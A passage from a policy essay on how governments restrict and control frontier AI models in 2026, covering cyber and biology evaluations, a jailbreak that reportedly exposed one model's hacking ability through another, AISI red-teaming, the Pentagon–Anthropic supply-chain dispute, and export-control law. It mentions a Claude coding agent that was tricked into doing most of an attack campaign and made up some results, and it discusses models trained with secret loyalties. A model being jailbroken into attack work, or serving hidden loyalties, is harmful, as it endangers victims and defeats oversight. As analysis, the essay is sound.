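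How Mythos compares with other companies' models is less clear. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* describes GPT-5.5 as matching Mythos. GPT-5.5 did nearly as well as Mythos on AISI's longest tasks, but it completed The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts and scored 34 per cent on ExploitBench.

By December 2026, newer models were more worrying than the June ones. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which matched or outperformed Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal cyber tests. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had built a harder cyber range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and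 cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

AISI had again switched off the safeguards, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC still took the result seriously enough to tell organisations to reassess their resilience now.

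There is less evidence from real attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tricked a Claude coding agent into doing an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about thirty organisations. The group breached a small number of them and had to check the agent's results because some were made up. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that AI lets attackers exploit existing gaps at greater scale but does not yet get them into systems where basic security is sound. Zero Energy has since weakened this conclusion, but results from a simulated network without defenders do not refute it.

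### Measured help with biological weapons

Biological misuse could do more harm than most hacking, but the risk is harder to measure because nobody can run the full experiment. The Anthropic system card uses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the scarce, world-class experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having crossed the lower threshold. It judged that the model fell short of the higher one, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

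The strongest evidence for the higher threshold came from a harmless stand-in for weapons work. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility, but six teams are too few to rule out luck. Graders estimated that similar plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but no team worked without the model to test that estimate.

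Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on virology questions that included images, against an expert average of 0.221. It also did better than 90 per cent of 57 leading specialists in the field at predicting how well RNA sequences would work. In a small chemistry trial, Anthropic found that chemists who had the model got significantly more help than those who had only the internet.

When five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, every plan still had critical gaps. Reviewers found the model weak at producing new ideas, too optimistic, and prone to carry out plans whose flaws it had already identified. Anthropic could not test any of the designs in a laboratory.

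The tests for restriction give different results for biology than for hacking. Biology could cause greater harm, and defence is slower because people's bodies cannot be patched like software. However, the evidence that AI gives extra help is weaker for biology, because so much depends on laboratory skill that a written plan does not measure. Restricting a small area of biology also has little effect on most users. Anthropic did this by filtering frontier biology on Fable 5 and creating a separate programme for vetted scientists.

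### Atomic secrets and exported encryption

The United States has tried to restrict dangerous knowledge before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material for power. Information normally becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is what lawyers call "born secret". It is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen with no access to government files, and it stays secret until the government releases it.

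Secrecy did not keep the bomb from other countries for long. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, with help from spies. Britain followed in 1952, although the Act had shut it out despite its part in the wartime project. In 1954 Congress rewrote the Act so that private companies could run reactors under licence and the government could share more with allies, but it kept the rule that weapons data are secret from the moment they are created.

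A court tested that rule in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had worked from public sources and interviews. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, barred publication. He reasoned that wrongly allowing the article might contribute to nuclear war, while wrongly barring it would curtail free speech. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, containing much the same information. The government dropped the case, and no higher court ever decided whether the rule is constitutional.

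Yet a reader of Morland's article was still a long way from having a hydrogen bomb. In the 1960s the weapons laboratory at Livermore had asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from unclassified literature, and they produced a credible design. But building a bomb also required plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which took enormous plants to make. Because access to these materials was controlled, some leakage of design knowledge was tolerable.

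Encryption involved no such material to control. Until 1996 the US government listed encryption software as a munition, arguing that strong codes would hide foreign targets from its intelligence agencies. Companies could easily get export permission only for weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has about a trillion possibilities and a 128-bit key about 3 × 10³⁸. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found a 40-bit key from the exported version of Netscape's web browser in eight days, using his institute's spare computing power.

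Meanwhile, strong encryption spread without permission. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, published his encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case. MIT Press printed PGP's code as a book because the rules did not cover print. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

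American companies complained that export limits were losing them sales, and banks and online shops needed strong encryption. In 1996 a National Research Council panel concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the harm. In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed exports of ordinary commercial encryption of any strength to most countries after a single review. In 2015 researchers found that many websites and browsers still supported the weaker encryption made for export, and that attackers could force them to use it.

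The two policies differed on almost every test. A nuclear weapon could kill a city, while strong encryption mainly made surveillance harder. Weapons designs had few civilian uses, and Congress loosened the rules on nuclear knowledge that was useful in power stations. Encryption was itself a defence, so the export rules made ordinary users of the exported products less secure. Nuclear controls also rested on a physical bottleneck, and encryption controls had no equivalent.

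AI hacking ability resembles encryption in that defenders need it too and several countries can develop it. For now, it also has a bottleneck somewhat like that of atomic weapons, because a frontier model runs in large data centres and its developer can keep the weights private. That bottleneck lasts only until a comparable model is available elsewhere.

### The June jailbreak under both accounts

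According to the government's June 2026 account, Amazon's researchers had found a way to get the full hacking ability of Mythos 5 through Fable 5, and Anthropic would not close it. If so, anyone with an account could have used an ability that, under test conditions, produced browser exploits about nine times in ten, compared with fewer than one in ten for Opus 4.8. The possible harm was severe, and attackers would have had much more help than Opus 4.8 could give them. They would have gained it while Glasswing's members were still patching the vulnerabilities they had found with it. Restricting access could work, at least for a while, because the weights had not left the computers that ran the model. Repairing the safeguard would have been a narrower measure, but if Anthropic refused, it was reasonable to take Fable 5 offline until the company made the repair.

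Even these facts do not support the order as Lutnick wrote it. The order left Americans free to use the jailbreak, and they lost that ability only because Anthropic decided to switch off the models for everyone. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose approved users already had the hacking ability without a jailbreak. Suspicion of a link to China was a separate complaint that might have justified removing a particular partner.

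If Anthropic's account is accurate, the order fails every test. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed only minor flaws, which means the harm was small, and gave attackers nothing they could not get from other models. The restriction could not have worked, because it took a useful tool from defenders while attackers could switch to another model the same evening. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. The classifier that Anthropic later added would also have been a narrower measure.

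The verdicts differ on extra help, and most of their other differences follow from that. Testers could narrow the disagreement by running the Firefox benchmark on Fable 5 through Amazon's jailbreak and checking whether the score is closer to Opus 4.8's 8.8 per cent or Mythos 5's 88.4 per cent. Neither side has published such a result.

AISI's attack on Fable 5 suggests that the truth may lie between the two accounts. According to Anthropic's system card, AISI's testers needed only a few hours to get the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. With about two more days, they sometimes got it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long one. This gives the government a better argument than Sacks's, because a patient attacker might combine many partial answers into something dangerous. But the system card was dated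 9 June, three days before the order, so the risk was not new. It was a reason to strengthen Fable 5's filters, or even to pause that model for everyone, but not to take Mythos 5 away from the foreign organisations Anthropic had already vetted.

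## When should the state take over development or use?

When the US Commerce Department cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic still held the models' weights and decided what to train next. A government that wants more control can compel a company to supply it, buy shares in the company, bring the leading developers into a single state-led project, or nationalise them. Unlike restricting users, these measures can let a state protect the weights from theft, direct what developers work on, and be the first to use what they build.

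| Measure | Protection of weights | Command over priorities | First use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compelled supply | No | Only for the goods ordered | Yes, for the goods ordered |
| Minority shareholding | No | Little, unless the shares carry special rights | No |
| Single state-led project | Yes, if the state guards them better than companies do | Yes | Yes |
| Nationalisation | The same, for the companies it takes over | Yes, for those companies | Yes |

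A state can run a single project without owning the companies in it. During the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, the US government owned the plants but hired companies such as DuPont to run them. The government could also nationalise one AI company and leave its rivals in private hands, though a president would probably need Congress to authorise that. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that he had no authority to seize them.

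The government has a firmer legal basis for compelling companies to supply it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept government orders for national defence and fill them first. President Trump used it in 2020 to order General Motors to make ventilators. With an AI model, however, the government may want a product the company already sells but on different terms, and it is unclear whether the Act lets the government demand those terms. In February 2026, the Defense Department threatened to use the Act in this way.

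### The Pentagon's demand

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been a satisfied customer of Anthropic. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see what the department did with Claude or enforce the limits technically.

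In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The department objected to a supplier having any say over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him and others that officials would have to call the company for permission to make an exception. If so, an officer might have had to wait for a company's consent mid-operation. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues that a supplier embedded in military systems cannot keep "a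 private veto over lawful operations", because companies, unlike elected officials, do not answer to the public.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop the department, its partners and other agencies from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

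Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it up to six months. He also threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The government was calling Claude a security risk while demanding that Anthropic keep supplying it for months. At about the same time, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

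Hegseth's ultimatum failed to compel Anthropic to drop its two restrictions, even though the company estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. RUSI treats the dispute as one example of Washington's growing attempts to show that it can regain control of frontier AI, in which it says little about regulation and is willing to use economic coercion at home.

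### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth formalized the designation in early March under two laws, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged the designation under each law in a different court. The law at issue in the California case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The law at issue in the Washington case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers manipulation by any person.

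In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and struck them down on 27 August. She found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The department based its case on a four-page memo warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. But Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it cannot change, watch or shut down a model once the department has installed it. Lin also found the memo hard to reconcile with an email that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, saying "I think we are very close here."

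The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports Judge Gregory Katsas's reasoning that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also rejected the claim of retaliation.

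The rulings differ partly because Lin relied on evidence that Anthropic cannot interfere with a model after delivery, while Katsas was concerned with what the company might build into a model before delivery. His concern is coherent, since Anthropic trains each new version. Lin answered that the department and its cloud providers test every model before using it. Nobody knows how reliably such tests would catch behaviour that a developer had deliberately hidden.

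Every supplier poses that risk, though, and the department conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its case against Anthropic in particular therefore depended on whether the company could be trusted, and Lin found no articulable basis for believing that it would sabotage its model. The Washington court deferred more to the military, but that deference does not supply the missing evidence.

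On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although the record of Congress's debates points to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November.

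For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Lin's ruling blocks Trump's ban across the rest of the government and Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic. The Pentagon told the Washington court in September that the ruling does not affect the designation under the 2018 law, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

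### Shares in AI companies

Part-ownership might give a government influence without ultimatums. On 5 June 2026, a week before the Commerce Department's order, Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) describes a proposed public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, while Anthropic was staying out. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cited the Financial Times as reporting that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that each leading company give 5 per cent of its equity to US sovereign funds. The idea was no firmer by October, when Trump, asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, told Time magazine, "I might" (Stan, 2026,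 *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

How much influence a government gains from owning shares depends on the rights attached to them. When the US government bought 10 per cent of Intel in 2025, it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. In the same year it obtained a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing certain plants. A golden share in an AI developer could include a veto over releases or the sale of weights. A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI held in a wealth fund would mostly entitle the public to a share of the profits. It would also give the government a financial interest in a company whose products it may need to restrict.

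### The case for a single project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness*, an essay published in June 2024, that some form of state-led AI project would exist in the US by 2027 or 2028. He expected AI to become powerful enough to decide wars, and thought the US government would not leave such a technology to start-ups. He expected developers and cloud companies to join the project more or less voluntarily rather than be literally nationalised, and to have a relationship with the Pentagon like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

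In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at virtually all mental work. It proposed multi-year contracts for AI and data-centre companies and the highest priority rating for their supplies under the Defense Production Act. Suppliers would have to fill the project's orders for chips and equipment before those of other customers.

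Aschenbrenner's deadline has not arrived, and in late 2026 private companies still trained the strongest models and held their weights, although the government could preview new models and had influence over who used them. Whether the government should take over more of this work depends largely on how well the companies guard the weights, how long an American lead would last, and who would restrain a government that controlled development.

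### Security and the length of a lead

Aschenbrenner accused the leading laboratories of treating security as an afterthought and argued that only a government could protect them from Chinese intelligence. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, supports part of his argument. It defines five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. Reaching that level would take years of work and help from the national security community.

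Governments have also failed to protect dangerous technology. Klaus Fuchs passed atomic bomb designs to the Soviet Union while working on the Manhattan Project. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the National Security Agency, and within weeks attackers used one in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. A government can also help several companies protect their model weights without merging the companies, so poor security is a better argument for strict standards than for a takeover.

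Aschenbrenner argues that a lead over China of a year or two, rather than a month or two, would leave time to slow down and make a dangerous system safe. Merging developers could lengthen the lead by pooling their computers. If three companies of equal size merged, they could carry out a training run three times as large as any of them could alone. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing by a factor of four to five each year. At that rate, a threefold increase is worth about eight to ten months. The gain would come only once, and the project would lose most of it if merging the teams and getting security clearances took six months.

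Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research nonprofit in Oxford, tentatively concluded in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that centralising development in one project would be a mistake. One project would end the race among American companies, but it could intensify the race with China, and the loss of competition might slow research. They found the effects on security and on the length of the lead over China unclear. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang object that China would notice a project of this size and might sabotage it rather than let the United States win.

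### Who would check the government?

Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentrated power. Aschenbrenner argued that elections, courts and a military chain of command are better safeguards than a chief executive's judgement. Hadshar and Davidson reply that a single project would remove some of the outside bodies that now restrain the government, including rival developers.

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar develop this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers, police and officials, and such people can refuse. AI systems that do this work could remove the need to ask them. The paper identifies three main dangers:

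- AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, as when a head of state deploys military robots that obey only him.
- Secret loyalties, which someone trains into a model so that it appears neutral but serves that person. The model might pass them on to the systems it helps to build.
- Exclusive access, where a few people control AI far better than anyone else's at tasks such as strategy, weapons design and hacking.

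A single project would create exclusive access by design, but keeping development private does not solve the problem, because a laboratory could reserve its best model for internal use. Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that a company could use such models to speed up its own research while outsiders knew little about it. Officials learned of Claude Mythos Preview before its release because Anthropic briefed them. A government preview tied to release may never cover a model that is never released. Davidson and his colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties, rules against helping with coups, and access to the strongest capabilities for several independent bodies.

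The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is evidence for both sides. The company refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons, that would let a government rely on fewer people who might disobey. Anthropic could refuse because it was independent, and a court outside the military protected it from some of the consequences. Inside a single state-led project, the same objection would come from a contractor or an employee, who would have less power to resist.

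But having several developers did not preserve the restrictions. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers, and OpenAI soon had a deal. A government that can choose among competing companies can look for the one that sets the fewest conditions. Rival developers are a strong check on the government only if they hold to similar limits or a law sets those limits for all of them.

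### What milder measures leave out

A takeover is also justified only if no milder measure would work as well. The government can make security standards a condition of its contracts, as it does for defence companies that hold military secrets. It can also get early use of a model without owning the developer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos around April, while Anthropic was suing the government.

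The best reason for a single project is that it would let the state redirect or halt all frontier development in the country at once, which milder measures do not easily allow. This reason is especially strong if the leading systems become too dangerous to keep improving at full speed. But the project would work only if the officials in charge were willing to stop, and they would have a strong reason to continue if it had been created to beat China.

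The case for a state takeover would be stronger if foreign spies kept stealing weights from companies that met strict security standards, or if a developer kept a dangerous model for itself and refused to let anyone examine it. In the second case, though, compulsory inspection would be a narrower remedy than nationalisation, and it would not give the officials who inspected the model sole control of it.

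## Who has the authority to restrict access, and who is let in?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, although the government owned no part of Anthropic and Congress had not voted on it. He used export-control law, which officials had mostly applied to things that leave the country, such as chips, machine tools and technical drawings. It is unsettled whether that law extends to someone in Paris who types a question to a computer in the United States and reads the answer. The Trump administration has since built a second system based on voluntary review of new models and lists of approved users, and it has kept most of the rules secret.

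### The legal basis of the June letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Rozenshtein notes that it had already used is-informed letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Such a letter lets the bureau act without first publishing a rule, but it must still have a legal basis. Mayer Brown found two legal bases in Lutnick's letter.

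One was section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets the bureau require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence in certain countries will get or use an item. BIS names countries including China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela in the section, and its list of intelligence bodies adds some in Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. The definitions are narrow. The user must be an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed forces or national guard, such as Russia's GRU, and the use must involve developing, making, running or repairing an item on US lists of military goods. A GRU unit that used Fable 5 to improve a military drone would fit both definitions, but a hospital in Japan would fit neither.

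Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking capabilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis. An intelligence officer can open an account from any country, which the government could cite to justify extending the finding to every foreigner. But the officer could also open one in the name of an American company, and the order did not restrict American companies.

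The choice of section 744.22 also affected licence applicants, because under the text as amended in 2022, BIS reviews applications under this section with a presumption of denial. That makes sense for sales to the GRU, but applied to the whole world, the same presumption would have covered an application on behalf of an allied hospital.

Lutnick's other ground was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which deals with "emerging and foundational technologies". Under that section, federal agencies first work together to identify technologies that are essential to national security. They must consider what other countries are developing, how controls would affect research in the United States, and whether controls would slow the technology's spread abroad. They must also give the public notice and a chance to comment. The Commerce Secretary then controls the technologies they identified,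 if necessary through interim measures "such as by informing a person that a license is required".

Congress expressly approved the use of letters only for technologies that the agencies have already identified. In questions published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four House members asked whether the department had followed this process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. The government could reasonably reply, as a matter of policy, that an interim control is of little use if it has to wait for a public consultation, but that argument is hard to reconcile with the wording of the section.

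Section 4817 also forbids the Secretary to use it against technology described in the part of US sanctions law that bars controls on "informational materials", such as books and films. The Harvard Law Review essay overlooks this exception and treats the bar as a limit that export regulations lack. No court has decided whether a model or its answers count as informational materials. Even if they do, the exception covers only controls under section 4817, so the government could still try to rely on section 744.22 alone.

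### Is an answer an export?

Both grounds apply only if there is an export in the first place. The answer depends on what Commerce says it is controlling:

| What Commerce might control | Foreigners affected | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Staff who handle them and anyone who receives a copy | Little, because a copy of the weights is a copy of the technology |
| Particular dangerous answers | Users who receive those answers | Commerce must link each kind of answer to an item it already controls |
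| All use of the running model | Every foreign user | BIS has treated remote use of software as a service, not an export |

Lutnick's letter covered all use. Rozenshtein points out that the law is better suited to controlling model weights than use, but a control on weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's own foreign staff.

The government's better argument is that the model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. The 2018 Act defines technology to include information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and the regulations use the similar word "required". Some equipment and software for cyberattacks is already on the control list. If a model explains to a foreign user how to build such a tool, the explanation may be controlled, and the company has clearly sent it to the user. Rozenshtein finds this position arguable, and it has the advantage of not relying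 on the claim that the user received the model, which the user did not.

But this argument covers far less than the letter did. Lutnick named two models but did not specify particular answers or which controlled items they would help anyone make. Most of what foreigners asked Fable 5 to do, such as drafting letters or correcting ordinary code, had nothing to do with cyberattacks. Commerce would need to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed in June.

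Commerce could also argue that selling a rival enough answers to copy a model through distillation might amount to handing over the technology. Anthropic would find it hard to dismiss this risk, because it has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extracted its models' abilities this way.

The Harvard Law Review essay makes two replies. The first is that, as BIS explained in 2016, potential access to a technology does not release it, since nothing has yet been revealed. The second relies on the bureau's distinction between source code, which programmers write and read, and object code, which a computer runs. Giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work out some of the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, giving someone a model's answer should not count as releasing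 the model just because distillation is possible.

The comparison fits a French student in Boston better than a company in Paris, because sending controlled object code out of the country is still an export. In either case, distillation takes an enormous number of questions, so limiting how many one customer may ask would address it more directly than barring the customer from asking any.

### Three opinions on cloud computing

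The main evidence against the government comes from its own export-control bureau. When a company asked whether it needed a licence to rent out computing power over the internet, BIS (2009) replied that the service was not subject to the regulations, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider also did not have to ask customers for their nationality.

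The bureau gave two more opinions along the same lines. In 2011 it considered foreign technicians who maintain a cloud company's servers. According to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*, it concluded that letting them do this work did not export the customers' content to them, though giving them access to other controlled technology could still count as an export. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) found that letting foreign customers use programs on an American server without downloading them was not an export of software, even when the customer was a foreign government and the program used restricted encryption.

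Companies have relied for years on the three opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026, but the opinions do not fit AI perfectly. The customer in the 2009 case brought its own data and chose the program to run, and the provider could not see what the program did. In an AI service, the developer's model writes the answer, which may contain something the customer did not know. The 2014 opinion also left some room to argue that such an answer is an export, since it said "there may be export of technology" when a server sends back its results. The 2009 opinion warned that different facts could lead to different obligations.

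The 2009 opinion also described a narrower power over services. Americans need a licence to provide a service they know will directly help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or help certain countries make missiles. This rule applies even when nothing is exported. It depends on what the provider knows about a particular customer, so it could justify cutting off a suspected weapons programme but not every foreigner at once.

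In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. The Senate had not passed it when Lutnick sent his letter. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. This is modest evidence, because one chamber's view in 2026 does not settle what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt about a power that already exists. But it is consistent with the three opinions.

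The Harvard Law Review essay considers whether the June order could have rested instead on the president's sanctions powers, which the Treasury has already used to stop Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia. It finds them an even weaker basis, partly because of the protection for informational materials. Rozenshtein called Commerce's authority "plausible", but he wrote before the text of the letter was public. With the text now available, the government's claim to authority looks strong for weights, arguable for certain answers, and weak for the worldwide ban on use, which is what the order imposed.

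### The 2025 rule on model weights

Commerce had a published rule about AI models in June 2026, though it had told its staff to ignore it. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS added the weights of certain advanced closed models to the control list as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. Companies were to comply from 15 May, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

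Commerce told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that it had only begun to rescind the rule at that point. Many lawyers, including Rozenshtein, have described the rule as rescinded by then, but GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded on 12 May 2026 that it was still legally in effect. A month later, Lutnick restricted two models by letter, although the regulations still contained an unused general rule on weights, made in public and open to comment. That rule would not have stopped remote users either, because they receive no weights.

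BIS removed the entry for model weights in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). No item on the control list now names model weights. To stop an American developer from selling a copy of its best model abroad, the government will probably need another letter or a new rule.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

A customer challenged the June order in court before Anthropic did. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and, as The Next Web (2026) reported, said it would also seek an injunction to stop the government from enforcing it. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes Legion's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use the model. Legion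 argued that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under both the export-control statute and the sanctions law.

A week later Lutnick lifted the order, and Legion dropped the case once foreign users had access again. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the law firm that represented the company, quotes one of its lawyers as saying that every company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". The firm has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is right that the lawsuit did not remove the threat, because no judge ruled on whether a model's answer is an export. A future customer would have to bring a new case, and if the next cut-off is also short, that case may also be dropped before a ruling.

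Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, worries that if nobody settles such questions, each letter becomes a precedent, and enough precedents start to work like a rule that no one has proposed or debated. Hoefer, a government-relations strategist, does not object to controls as such. He points out that the government already tests frontier models but has no published standard for which test results lead to which restrictions.

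### Executive Order 14409

President Trump had set up a gentler procedure ten days before the June letter. Executive Order 14409, which appears in full in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

1. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, on the basis of a classified test of the model's cyber skills.
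2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government "collaborate" to choose those partners.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so a developer that follows all the steps may keep the public waiting much longer than a month. An earlier draft, from May, would have given the government up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

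When the executive order came out, WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* told the law firm's clients that the order gave the government no veto and let developers decide when to release their models. The order says that "nothing in this section" authorises mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, later called the June letter a stark contradiction of this promise. The letter did not legally contradict it, because the promise covers only the section on frontier models. A later section preserves every power that agencies already had, including Commerce's power over exports, so developers could not rely on the order as a general assurance against licensing.

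The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, focuses more on what the review might miss. A developer can decline to take part, 30 days may be too short to find a model's dangerous abilities, and the secret threshold may be too narrow. The order's test measures only cyber skills, so a model that was exceptionally good at biology but mediocre at hacking could fall below the threshold. The government would also be storing sensitive details about many companies' models in its own systems, making them an attractive target for spies.

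### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

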